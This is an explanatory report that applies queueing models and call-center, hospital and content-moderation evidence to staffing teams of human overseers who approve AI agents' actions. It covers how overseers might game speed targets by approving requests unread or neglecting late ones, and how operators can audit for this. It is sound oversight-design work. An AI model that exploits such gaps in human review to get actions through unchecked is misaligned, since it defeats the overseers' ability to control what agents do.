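None of these studies involved people who approve or refuse an AI agent's proposed actions. The biggest difference is that an overseer can save time by checking less. The supermarket's cashiers had little scope to do this, because the store required very accurate transactions and nearly always got them. An overseer with a personal queue might answer 10% faster because they waste less time, or because they skip the last page of the log. If overseers in a pool are slower, they might be loafing, or they might be reading everything because nobody is pressing them. Handling times alone don't show which explanation is correct.

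The quality checks in the hospital study don't settle the matter either. Deaths in an emergency department are rare and have many causes, while a wrongly approved action may go unnoticed for weeks. Overseers also see waiting agents only as a number on a screen, which may put less pressure on them than a line of shoppers would, whether the queue is shared or their own.

An operator could test this in its own pool by having each overseer switch between a shared queue and a personal one in random order. If handling times are roughly exponential, detecting a 7% slowdown takes about 4,300 requests under each arrangement. A pool that gets 400 requests an hour would receive enough for both in less than three eight-hour shifts, but the test should run longer because each overseer's requests resemble one another.

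Errors take longer to measure. The operator would have to mix in harmless test requests that an overseer should refuse. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% in the share refused would take about 900 tests under each arrangement, or nearly 30 eight-hour shifts if one request in 50 is a test.

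## Recorded data: call centers and coding agents against the models' assumptions

Call centers log when each call arrives, how long it waits and how it ends, so researchers can check the Erlang models against what happened. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, did this for an Israeli bank's call center, which had at most 19 people on duty. In 1999, the center received more than 1.2 million calls, and about 450,000 of the callers asked for a person. Koole, Li and Ding (2024), in *Call center data analysis and model validation*, had records of 1.5 million calls to a Rotterdam center in 2014, plus a second log of what each of its 312 employees was doing. There is much less evidence on AI agents.

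### Random arrivals at an unpredictable rate

Both studies tested for Poisson arrivals without knowing the arrival rate. If arrivals are Poisson and the rate is constant within a short block of time, the calls in that block should fall at random moments across it, however many there are. For one type of call on a January day in Rotterdam, every 15-minute block passed this test, but one half-hour block and two one-hour blocks failed. In one of the one-hour blocks that failed, calls rose from 24 in the first half-hour to 57 in the second, so the rate was clearly not constant.

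At the bank, a test of 48,000 calls in six-minute blocks rejected an exact Poisson process, but the deviation was so small that the result would have been borderline with 22,000 calls.

These tests can't detect a rate that differs from one day to the next, because they take the number of calls in each block as given. Brown and colleagues found the rate hard to predict. Using the previous day's volume cut the prediction error by about half, but the forecast rate was still uncertain by 16% at midday and 25% in the early morning and late evening. The 15% uncertainty in load assumed earlier is therefore realistic for a small call center, and perhaps a little low.

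Forecasts in ordinary business use can be worse. Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison, in *Evaluating the Erlang C and Erlang A Models for Call Center Modeling*, cite a comparison of forecast and actual call volumes over four months for 11 call-center projects. The average error was more than 10% in eight projects and more than 25% in four.

Human callers pass the Poisson test because they mostly call for unrelated reasons, but agents' requests may be more closely linked. An operator could run the same test on its own log, though it detects a drifting rate better than a burst. Suppose 100 requests arrive in a 15-minute block, 20 of them at the same instant halfway through. The test measures the largest gap between the share of requests that have arrived and the share of time that has passed. The burst creates a gap of about 10 percentage points, which is within the range of up to 14 points that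 chance alone produces in 19 blocks out of 20. Counting requests by the minute works better here, because one minute would have about 25 requests and the others five or six.

### Handling times, differences between people and breaks

Calls to the bank took 201 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 248 seconds and a median of 124. Their distribution was very close to lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Koole and colleagues found the same shape in Rotterdam. The exponential distribution is therefore wrong, but the error is small enough that the formulas are still useful. With the bank's figures, the Allen–Cunneen factor is 1.26, which would raise the mean wait for the team of five from 3.3 minutes to 4.2.

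Using the median as the "typical" handling time would be a larger mistake. At the bank, it would have understated the load by 38%.

To find out which simplifications matter, Koole and colleagues simulated each of 237 days at the Rotterdam center 1,000 times. They compared the predicted share of calls answered within 60 seconds with the actual share. The simulations used the actual number of calls, so the errors below don't include errors from bad forecasts of call volume.

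| Simplification | Average error in service level |
|---|---|
| Poisson arrivals only | 3.0 points |
| Exponential handling times with the right daily mean | 2.9 points |
| No wrap-up time | 4.2 points |
| Exponential handling times and patience, as in Erlang A | 4.5 points |
| Exponential patience | 4.9 points |
| Same handling times all year | 5.7 points |
| No breaks | 8.5 points |

Random variation alone would produce an error of about 3 points, so the first two versions are about as accurate as any model could be. Leaving out wrap-up, which took only 3.3 seconds on average, made the predictions noticeably worse.

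Mean handling times changed from day to day, partly because different people were at work. Handling times differed significantly in 76% of pairs of employees. New employees also got faster over their first months. Depending on the type of call, these differences explained between 15% and 64% of the daily variation. Overseers will probably differ at least as much, since some will know a particular kind of agent far better than others. A planner should use the handling times of the people who will be on the shift.

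Breaks caused the largest error, even though they took up only 6.7% of the staff's time, because that time comes out of the spare capacity. With 50 overseers on duty, breaks at that rate leave an average of fewer than 47 at their posts. For 45 erlangs of work, Erlang C gives a mean wait of 26 seconds with 50 overseers, 2 minutes with 47 and 5 minutes with 46. *An Uncertainty Quantification Method for Inexact Simulation Models* (2017) reports a similar problem with the Israeli bank's data. Its simulation underestimated waits when many staff were present, possibly because not all of them were working all the time.

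### How long callers are willing to wait

Patience is hard to measure because most callers are answered before they would hang up. If someone is answered after a minute, the record shows only that they were willing to wait at least that long. Averaging the waits of people who hung up gives a figure that is far too low. In the earlier pool of 40 overseers with 40 erlangs of load, the requests that time out have waited well under a minute on average, although the mean patience is 6 minutes.

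The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each moment of waiting, it divides the number of callers who hang up by the number still waiting, then combines these rates into a distribution of how long callers will wait before hanging up. Callers who get an answer are counted only until then.

Callers' patience at the bank was not exponentially distributed. They were most likely to hang up within a few seconds of joining the queue and again after about 60 seconds, when the system repeated its recorded message. In Rotterdam, hang-ups peaked every 25 or 26 seconds, also when a message played. Patience also depended on the purpose of the call. The bank served 8.7 stock-trading customers for each one who hung up, but only 1.6 potential new customers for each one who did.

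Even so, the share of callers who hung up rose almost in proportion to the mean wait, as Erlang A predicts. Across 3,867 hours at the bank, the mean wait explained 87.5% of the variation in that share. Because of this proportionality, patience can be estimated by dividing the mean wait by the share of requests lost. In the pool of 40, that is 23 seconds divided by 6.3%, or about 6 minutes.

The operator sets the timer on an agent's request and therefore knows exactly when the request will expire. So patience should be the one input that is easier to obtain for agents than for callers, unless users often cancel the task while the agent is waiting.

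### How well the Erlang models predict

Brown and colleagues sorted the bank's 3,867 hours by how busy they were, combined them into 86 groups and compared each group with Erlang A's predictions. The formula slightly overestimated waits and hang-ups in moderately and heavily loaded hours. Its predictions of the share of callers who had to wait were very good except at the extremes. In quiet hours, more callers waited than predicted, probably because free staff didn't always pick up at once. The researchers concluded that Erlang A gives useful upper bounds for a center like this one, and that planning with it could be an improvement over using Erlang C.

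However, the bank's data did not include the number of staff on duty, so the researchers had to infer it, and any error in that estimate would shift the comparison. The Rotterdam log recorded staffing, and the models erred in the other direction on its data. With Erlang A's assumptions of exponential handling times and patience, the actual service level beat the median prediction on only 18% of days.

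Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison tested the formulas against a simulation instead of call records. Their 2010 paper, *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, found that Erlang C could be significantly wrong. The follow-up added Erlang A and covered centers with 10 to 100 staff and utilization between 65% and 95%. In the simulation, forecast errors had a standard deviation of up to 20%, some staff worked faster than others, and some callers hung up as soon as they had to queue.

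Erlang C tended to predict worse service than the simulation produced, because it ignores callers who hang up. Erlang A was more accurate overall but tended to predict better service than the simulation did, so planners who rely on it may hire too few people. Neither formula was more accurate under all conditions. The results depend on how realistic the simulation is, and they cover only centers with enough staff for the forecast load.

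Forecast error probably explains much of the optimism. For the pool of 50, with patience equal to handling time and a constant load of 40 erlangs, Erlang A predicts that about 2 requests an hour go unanswered. If half of all shifts bring 34 erlangs and the other half 46, the average load is still 40, but the pool loses about 6 requests an hour. Quiet shifts can reduce losses by at most about 2 an hour, while busy shifts raise them to about 12.

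An operator can reduce this error by running Erlang A for several possible loads and averaging the results. The operator can also use the formula to grade forecasts, as *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2010) does. This helps because a forecast 10% too low usually does more harm than one 10% too high, and a plain percentage error weights them equally.

### Busy periods and hurried answers

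The Erlang models also assume that people work at the same speed however long the queue is. At the bank, regular calls took longer at the busiest times of day. Brown and colleagues looked for a causal link and concluded that more customers who needed lengthy service called at those times, and that the volume of calls wasn't slowing staff down. If AI agents' requests follow the same pattern, an operator who multiplies the hourly number of requests by the all-day average handling time will underestimate the workload at the peak.

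The cashiers in the Shanghai supermarket did speed up when lines were long, but an overseer might do so by reading less. In an extreme case of avoiding work, staff at the bank's call center hung up on customers to get extra rest. This was the main reason that 7% of calls from January to October lasted less than ten seconds. The share fell to 2% after the center's manager discovered the problem and dealt with it. Brown and colleagues add that this is not uncommon and often happens where employers reward short calls or a large number of them. Rotterdam also had many very short calls, but the researchers checked with the manager and attributed them to lost connections. Very short handling times are a reason to investigate, but they don't show the cause.

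The equivalent for an overseer is to approve a request without reading it. Suppose overseers in the pool of 50, which gets 450 requests an hour, approve 5% of them this way, taking a few seconds each. The load drops from 45 erlangs to about 43 and the mean wait from 26 seconds to about 10, but 22 or 23 actions an hour go ahead without a real review. Unlike a customer who is cut off and can call again, an agent that gets a wrongful approval carries out the action.

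To find out whether real overseers tire as Turan's simulated ones did, an operator would need to compare error rates at different queue lengths and different points in a shift.

### How developers check coding agents

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, described at the start, show why the agent stops but not how long each answer takes. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give a better picture of the work, but they took place in July and August 2025, so some of the habits may have changed.

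The 17 developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent work. Most split large tasks into small ones and checked the output of each. A team that took over this work would therefore get many finished pieces of code to review, as well as quick yes-or-no questions.

How long developers spent reviewing agents' code depended on what was at stake. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Several found agents' code slow to review because they hadn't written it. An overseer in a shared pool may not have set the task either, so reviews there could take even longer.

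Experience helped developers decide where to look. One described knowing which things the agent usually got wrong and which it almost always got right. Relying on this knowledge may save time without much loss of safety, as long as the agent doesn't change. After a model update, an overseer who relies on it could look in the wrong places.

Corrections add hidden work. When an agent revised its code, developers felt they had to review all of it again, since the agent might have changed other parts too. If a share p of reviews ends in a correction and each corrected version needs another full review, a piece of work needs an average of

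1/(1 − p)

reviews. With p at 30%, the team of five would have 5.7 erlangs of work instead of 4 and could not keep up.

As shortcuts, many developers also assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and some assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests. These assumptions keep reviews short, but they are wrong if the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error. The interviews don't show how often that happened, and 17 participants are too few to estimate how common each shortcut is.

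### What an operator would need to log

The main inputs to a queueing model of a shared team are when requests arrive, how long they take to handle, and how strongly requests from copies of the same AI model are correlated. Neither the Claude Code figures nor the interviews provide these. Call-center values are a poor substitute because callers, unlike copies of an AI model, don't share the same software. An operator will have to collect its own data, and can use the two call centers' records as a guide to what is worth recording.

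| What to record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| When the agent asked, with an ID that stays the same if it asks again | Arrival rate, bursts, repeated requests |
| When an overseer opened the request, decided, and was free again | Waiting and handling times |
| How the wait ended, and what the agent did next | Timeouts, unreviewed actions |
| Who was on duty, and when they took breaks | Actual staffing, differences in speed |
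| Model version, type of task, tools and outside services in use | Correlation between agents |
| The decision, and whether it later proved wrong | Quality at different loads |

The fixed ID solves a problem that call-center researchers have had to work around. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which builds a simulator from the Technion's archive of call records, estimates repeat calls by counting people who call again within 24 hours, but only for the half of calls that identify the caller. Missouri's benefits call centers didn't track redials at all, so Daw and colleagues looked for patterns in daily call volume. They found that each day's volume was linked to the volumes one to two and seven to nine days before, which is consistent with people calling back.

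Mean handling time doesn't take long to estimate. If handling times vary as much as the bank's calls did, about 2,300 requests are enough to estimate the mean to within 5%. The earlier mixture of approvals and investigations would require about 6,100. A pool that gets 400 requests an hour would receive either number within two eight-hour shifts. It should still collect data for several weeks, because the overseers and the agents' tasks change.

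Correlation takes longer to estimate. When the correlation between any two agents is as small as 0.0045, it is too small to detect by comparing individual agents, so the operator has to study how total requests vary from shift to shift. If the true uncertainty is 15%, 50 shifts of data would give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The operator can also measure the effect of a model update by giving the new version to a random half of the agents first. If only that half starts asking for help more often, the update is the likely cause, and the overseers have handled only about half the increase that a full rollout would have caused.

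However, fifty shifts may not include a single major fault. A log from ordinary weeks can't show how many agents would stop if a login service failed. To find out, the operator needs to know which agents depend on the service, and could cut off access for a small test group to see how many ask for help.

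## Observed effects of waiting-time targets

An operator that logs how long AI agents wait will probably set a target based on those times. Call centers and hospitals have done this for decades. Their staff changed how they worked to meet the targets, though not always as managers intended.

### What each measure leaves out

Suppose two teams each answer ten requests, with a limit of five minutes. Their waits, in minutes and sorted by length, are:

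Team A: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7

Team B: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 45, 90

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Service level (5 minutes) | 80% | 80% |
| Mean wait | 2.4 min | 14.6 min |
| 90th percentile | 6 min | 45 min |
| Average excess over 5 minutes | 0.3 min | 12.5 min |
| Longest wait | 7 min | 90 min |

A service level counts how many waits exceed the limit but doesn't measure how far they exceed it. A percentile target has a similar gap, since "80% within five minutes" means the same as "an 80th percentile of at most five minutes". Raising the percentile only reduces the number of requests that can wait indefinitely without affecting the result.

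The mean reflects long waits, but a few terrible waits can produce the same mean as many mediocre ones. *A discussion of service level metrics* (2010), a post on the blog Call Center Mathematics, gives the example of four calls that wait 0, 10, 30 and 100 seconds. Their mean is 35 seconds, the same as for four calls that each wait 35. The post instead proposes the average excess, which is the time waited beyond the limit, averaged over all calls, with those answered within the limit counted as zero.

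None of these measures works without a count of abandoned requests. If Team B's agents gave up after ten minutes and the operator scored only answered requests, the team's service level would rise to 100%.

### Why it pays to neglect late requests

Answering a request that has already passed the limit can't improve the service level. According to the blog post, a team that cares only about its service level should therefore answer the oldest request still within the limit and ignore the late ones.

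Even a team that eventually answers every request can gain a lot this way. For the pool of 50 overseers with 48 erlangs of work and a one-minute limit, the table compares answering the oldest request first with answering late requests only when no request within the limit is waiting. The comparison uses the assumptions of Erlang C.

| Measure | Oldest first | Late requests last |
|---|---|---|
| Service level (1 minute) | 50% | 94% |
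| 90th percentile | 5.8 min | 56 s |
| Mean wait | 125 s | 125 s |
| Average excess over 1 minute | 89 s | 103 s |
| Mean wait of late requests | 4 min | 28 min |

The mean wait stays the same because the overseers do the same work in a different order. About 31 requests an hour now wait an average of 28 minutes. If the oldest went first, fewer than one request in 10,000 would wait that long. The service level and the 90th percentile improve greatly, but the average excess gets worse. Of the measures in the table that an operator might use as a target, only the average excess would discourage neglecting these requests.

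### Contracts that reward neglect

Gurvich, Armony and Mandelbaum (2008) note in *Service-Level Differentiation* that a call center may set its own target, such as answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds, or agree to one in a contract with a client. A contract gives the center a stronger incentive to meet the target because money depends on it.

Milner and Olsen (2008), in *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, studied a call center that served customers with and without contracts. It gave contract customers priority only outside peak hours, when priority helped them least. Milner and Olsen show that this is rational if the contract sets a target for a percentile of delay, at least in the limiting case they analyze. Answering contract calls on time at the peak would take a lot of capacity, so the center does better to serve other customers then and meet the target by answering contract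 calls promptly when there are few calls.

Olsen explains in *Some phone agreements have a catch* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2005) that a call center required to answer 80% of calls quickly has no obligation to the other 20% and will probably neglect them when it is busiest. Contract customers can even get worse service than they would have without a contract.

An operator that pays a vendor to oversee its agents runs the same risk. If 20% of the requests arrive within two hours of the day, the vendor can answer all of those late and still meet an 80% target by answering the rest on time. The vendor would be most tempted to do this during a surge.

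Milner and Olsen recommend contract terms that reflect the second moment of delay, which is the average of the squared waits. Squaring gives long waits much more weight. Team B's mean wait is 6 times Team A's, but its mean squared wait is nearly 90 times as large.

The operator can also shorten the period over which it measures the vendor. Baron and Milner (2009), in *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements*, compare agreements based on each customer's wait, on waits over a short period such as a rush hour, or on waits over a long horizon. Measuring the rush hour by itself prevents the vendor from offsetting long rush-hour waits with short waits at night.

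Short periods make the score noisier, though. If each of 400 requests in an hour independently has an 80% chance of a timely answer, the hourly score has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and falls below 80% about half the time. To meet the target in 95% of hours, the team would need to average about 83%, or about 88% with 40 requests an hour. Real teams would need a higher average, because requests that arrive close together tend to have similar waits.

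### The four-hour target in English hospitals

Since 2004, England has required its emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer a set share of patients within four hours of arrival. This target was 98% at first and fell to 95% in November 2010. The four hours include examination and treatment as well as waiting, so the closest equivalent for overseers is the time from an agent's request to the overseer's decision.

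Hospitals had strong reasons to comply. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the weekly target owed about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Many departments installed software that alerted doctors as patients approached the limit.

*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, reports that more than 10% of patients left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit.

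*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) estimates the deadline's effects from 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The researchers had no data from before the target and no hospitals without it, so they fitted a smooth curve to stays shorter than 3 hours or longer than 6 hours 40 minutes, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each time in between without a deadline. They did the same for treatment and deaths, adjusting for patients who left earlier because of the deadline.

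| Outcome for affected patients | Estimated effect of the deadline |
|---|---|
| Time in the department | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Time for patients moved to before the limit | 59 minutes shorter |
| Tests in the department | 4.6% more |
| Hospital admissions | 12% more |
| Cost over 30 days | 5% higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 14% fewer |
| Deaths within a year | 3.1% fewer |

The version that Gruber and colleagues published in 2023 keeps the two main estimates, 21 minutes and 14%.

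The deadline distorted some medical decisions. The extra admissions did not significantly increase procedures or days in the hospital, so many of them were probably made only to meet the deadline. Yet fewer patients died, and mortality fell more in diagnosis groups with larger cuts in waiting, but not in groups with more extra admissions. In their summary for VoxEU, the researchers say that these comparisons between groups are not causal but strongly suggest that shorter waits reduced deaths.

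The mortality estimate depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were similar to those who still stayed more than four hours. The two groups matched on age and the share who came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. The study compares hospitals with and without the deadline while holding their staff and software constant, so it doesn't measure the policy's full effect.

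### Critics, defenders and the target today

Galloway, in *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, accuses hospitals of gaming their waiting-time figures and leaving the sickest patients at risk. Gruber and colleagues checked for false times by looking at the last digit of each recorded length of stay, and concluded that hospitals had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of records. But they found that staff turned from newly arrived patients to those about to reach the limit, which lengthened the stays of new patients who were likely to need three hours or more.

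Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson, two emergency consultants quoted by Medical Xpress (2017), defend the target. They recall full departments, long waits and poor care before 2004, and see no realistic alternative to it.

There is also evidence that long delays are themselves dangerous. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. The study is observational, so sicker patients or fuller hospitals could explain part of the link. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) used the result to argue against a plan to abolish the target.

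The target's formal standard is still 95%, but according to Patient Safety Learning, hospitals last met it in 2015 and must now reach only 82% in 2026/27. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* (October 2025) sets a goal of 85% by the end of 2028/29. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine objects in *NHSE’s three-year healthcare plan ‘offers no meaningful roadmap’ to tackle long waits* (2025) that this goal is far below the standard. Hospitals reached 77.1% in March 2026, just short of that month's goal of 78%, according to NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026).

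Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's benefits from years when most hospitals met it or came close. Those benefits may not carry over to hospitals where about a quarter of patients stay longer than the target allows.

The framework also asks hospitals to reduce the number of patients who wait more than 12 hours, which the four-hour share doesn't measure. In October 2025, 74.1% of patients were within the four-hour limit and 54,314 waited more than 12 hours for a bed after the decision to admit them, according to The Independent's *NHS hospital performance in England* (2025). By January, the share had fallen 1.6 points to 72.5%, but the number of 12-hour waits had risen 32% to a record 71,517 (The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026)). A shortage of beds could produce this pattern without any gaming.

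The count also depends on when the clock starts. These 12-hour waits are measured from the decision to admit, so a patient who spent eight hours waiting for that decision and five more for a bed is not counted. England also publishes a count of waits measured from arrival.

### Speed targets and quick approvals

A doctor short of time could end the measured wait by admitting a patient, which cost money but kept the patient under medical care. An overseer can usually end it fastest by approving the request, which lets the action go ahead. Time pressure therefore pushes overseers toward the riskier choice. Speed also brings less benefit in most cases, because making a coding agent wait an extra hour rarely puts anyone's life at risk.

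Approving requests without reading them shortened the mean wait in an earlier example, and it also raises the service level. In the pool of 50 with 48 erlangs of work, approving one request in twenty this way would raise the share answered within a minute from 50% to 80%.

The target would do less harm if overseers could respond cautiously as quickly as they can approve. For example, the software could let an overseer put a doubtful action on hold with one click and send it to a colleague for a longer investigation. The request should keep its original start time, or overseers could use the hold to restart the measured waiting time.

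An operator can look for the hospitals' pattern in its own log by plotting the number of decisions, the share approved and the share later found wrong against the time since each request. If approvals jump just before the limit, overseers may be rushing. But requests that take longer may differ from the rest, so a better test is to randomly assign different limits, such as 10 or 15 minutes, to similar requests and see whether the jump moves with the limit.

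### Pairing speed with quality

No single measure discourages both neglect and careless approval, so an operator needs at least one measure for each problem. Overseers can game the additional measures too.

| Paired measure | Problem it exposes | How a team could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest open request | Neglect after the limit | Close it and have the agent ask again | Keep the first request's ID and start time |
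| Audited error rate | Approval without reading | Refuse anything doubtful | Count needless refusals as errors too |
| Share settled by timeout | Requests nobody answered | Approve just before the timer runs out | Audit last-minute decisions separately |

Managers can game these measures too. A longer timer can reduce the share of requests settled by timeout simply by making agents wait longer, so the operator should report the timer's length next to the share and start a new data series whenever the timer changes.

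Audits work only if overseers can't tell which decisions someone will check. If test requests look different from real ones, overseers can read the tests carefully and skim the rest. Having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of real decisions avoids this problem, but a reviewer who sees the first answer may simply agree with it.

Audits, like test requests, take many shifts to reveal a change. To detect a rise in wrongful approvals from 1% to 2%, an operator would have to audit about 2,300 approvals before the change and another 2,300 after it. If the pool handles 400 requests an hour, approves nearly all of them and has 5% rechecked, each set takes about 15 eight-hour shifts. At 6 minutes each, the rechecks add 2 erlangs of work.

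During those weeks, a manager would see faster answers long before any rise in errors. An operator that pays bonuses for speed should therefore withhold them until that period's audit is complete, and pay nothing if the error rate exceeds a fixed ceiling. Basing bonuses on a weighted average of speed and errors would work poorly, because a team could offset wrongful approvals by answering faster.

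## Observed practice: staffing content moderation

Content moderation is probably the largest existing operation in which software refers uncertain cases to shared teams of people. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Meta's figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers for Facebook in mid-2023. Spending ten seconds on each post would take about a million full-time reviewers, so software has to decide nearly all of the cases.

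### From score to appeal

A classifier first estimates how harmful a post is likely to be. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one and sends the rest to a reviewer.

In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe how Facebook, where they worked, then handles the post. It becomes a "job" in a queue with others that share attributes such as language, region or suspected violation. A reviewer with the right skills leaves the post up, passes the job to someone else or takes action, such as removing the post. Some videos return to the queue later for another check.

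Each user report also creates a job, even if someone has already reported the same post. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech, covering only 30,128 pieces of content, according to Social Media Today. Grouping the reports by post would have avoided up to 47% of the reviews.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user its reasons. The user can then appeal, and Article 20 doesn't allow the platform to decide the appeal by automated means alone, so reviewers must still help decide appeals against automated decisions.

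### What the transparency reports reveal

The DSA requires the largest platforms to report every six months on their moderation, including their reviewers' qualifications and languages. The first reports in a common format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports for eight platforms. The table gives the number of times each platform acted on its own initiative against a breach of its terms in the second half of 2025, and the performance it reported for its automated systems. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags.

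| Platform | Actions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 96% | 93% |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 97% | 73% |
| YouTube, without ads | 30.0 million | 86% | 0.15% |
| X | 20.9 million | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 94% | 95% |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 98% | 87% |

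YouTube's recall is so low that the company probably measured something different from the others. Facebook also reported 100% accuracy, even though its system missed about half of all violations. Both figures can be correct if violations are rare. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall misses 480 of them and wrongly flags about 22 other posts. It still classifies about 99.95% of posts correctly, which rounds to 100%. Accuracy is therefore almost useless for deciding how many reviewers a platform needs.

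The action counts are also uncertain. Platforms must submit each decision to a public database, and the counts there should match those in their reports. But the reports from LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube list more than 25 times as many of these actions as the database does.

The database's timestamps don't reliably show how long posts wait for a reviewer. At Pinterest, the median time from a post's creation to the decision was 372 days, but most of that may have passed before anyone flagged the post. X reported making nearly all its decisions manually and on the day of the post, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, which is closer to a service-level figure. *Trading nuance for scale* found that manual moderation often takes longer than automated moderation, though people presumably also get the harder cases.

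TikTok's latest figures give little indication of its moderators' workload. It removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. That leaves about 6 million removals for its 3,738 EU moderators, or 13 each per working day. Their actual workload must be much larger, because it also includes appeals and posts they leave up.

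Errors by the software add to that workload. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, as TikTok's precision for the previous six months implies, the software removed about 2.3 million uploads by mistake. Even if every affected user appealed and each appeal took two minutes to review, the appeals would occupy only about 75 full-time reviewers. But users whose posts broke the rules can also appeal, and there are far more of them.

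### How languages divide the pool

A reviewer who reads only German can't help with a backlog in Greek. The Erlang C formula can be used to calculate how many extra reviewers a team needs when it is divided by language. The table shows how many reviewers have to be on duty so that no more than 18% of posts wait.

| Work in one language | Reviewers on duty | Utilization | Posts that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
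| 1 erlang | 3 | 33% | 9% |
| 10 erlangs | 14 | 71% | 17% |
| 120 erlangs | 133 | 90% | 17% |

If each of the EU's 24 official languages had 10 erlangs of work, separate teams would need 336 reviewers on duty, while a single pool of people who could read all 24 languages would need 258.

Round-the-clock cover is a further burden on the smallest languages. Keeping one person on duty at all times in each of 24 languages takes about 100 people, even if hardly any posts need review. Kroet (2024) reports in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. TikTok had also cut the number of English, French and German moderators while adding people not assigned to a language. Such people can form a shared pool to review images that need no translation.

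For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 to estimate what language teams could achieve. No automated system they tested could reliably tell hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Reviewers would therefore have to read 32,000 of every million tweets to find about 1,450 hateful ones, or 22 for each one found.

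They then simulated reviewers working down a list of tweets ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the reviewers prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Moderation worked reasonably well in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many because of its volume of tweets and the software's weaker performance.

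Preventing 80% of the engagement would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. Tonneau and colleagues deliberately made these estimates high by assuming a slower review process than platforms probably use. The estimates describe Twitter before its change of ownership, so they are better evidence of how unevenly it staffed languages than of what X needs now.

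### Deadlines in law

Several laws set time limits that work like service levels. Under the EU's Regulation 2021/784, a platform must remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent, counted from a valid request by the person shown. India's amended IT rules of February 2026 cut the time for obeying a court or government order from 36 hours to three, and the time for acting on a complaint about intimate images from 24 hours to two.

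These limits apply to every case, unlike a typical call center's target. A low average wait does not excuse a platform if an order arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody at work can act on it. Platforms therefore need someone on duty at all hours who can act on these orders, even if such orders are rare.

The limits also apply to removal, and a platform can always meet them by removing the post without reading it. This resembles approving an agent's action just to meet a time limit, except that the quick answer blocks something instead of letting it through.

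Ofcom, the British regulator, lets platforms decide how many moderators to employ. Its codes on illegal content recommend that large or risky services set targets for both speed and accuracy, and employ enough people to meet them. When planning their staffing, these services should allow for sudden increases in workload and for the languages their British users need.

### Simulating Facebook's queues

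Makhijani and colleagues built the QUEST simulator because Facebook's review system didn't fit the assumptions of the standard queueing formulas. The arrival rate and the number of reviewers kept changing, and there were sometimes too few reviewers for the work. How much a delay mattered depended on how many people saw the post and how harmful it was, which nobody knew until a reviewer had looked at it. Facebook also couldn't easily run experiments, because reviewers work on several queues and a change to one affects the others.

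QUEST replays recorded jobs, handling times, skills and schedules so planners can see the effect of a change, such as moving a queue to a review center in Texas, before they make it.

| | Reviewers' time | Work | Utilization | Mean turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 hours | 1,601 hours | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 hours | 1,653 hours | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

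The move increases the workload by 3% and makes turnaround seven times as long. Spare time falls from 59 hours to 7, so the result fits the theory well, even though the system is much more complicated than an Erlang C queue.

The simulator also helps planners choose which job goes first. For reports that might need urgent escalation, Makhijani and colleagues tested the priority score

p(t) = probability of escalation + α · commit(t)

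where commit(t) rises with the time the job has waited. A higher α means fewer missed deadlines but slower handling of the urgent cases. A platform judged only on its deadlines would choose a high α.

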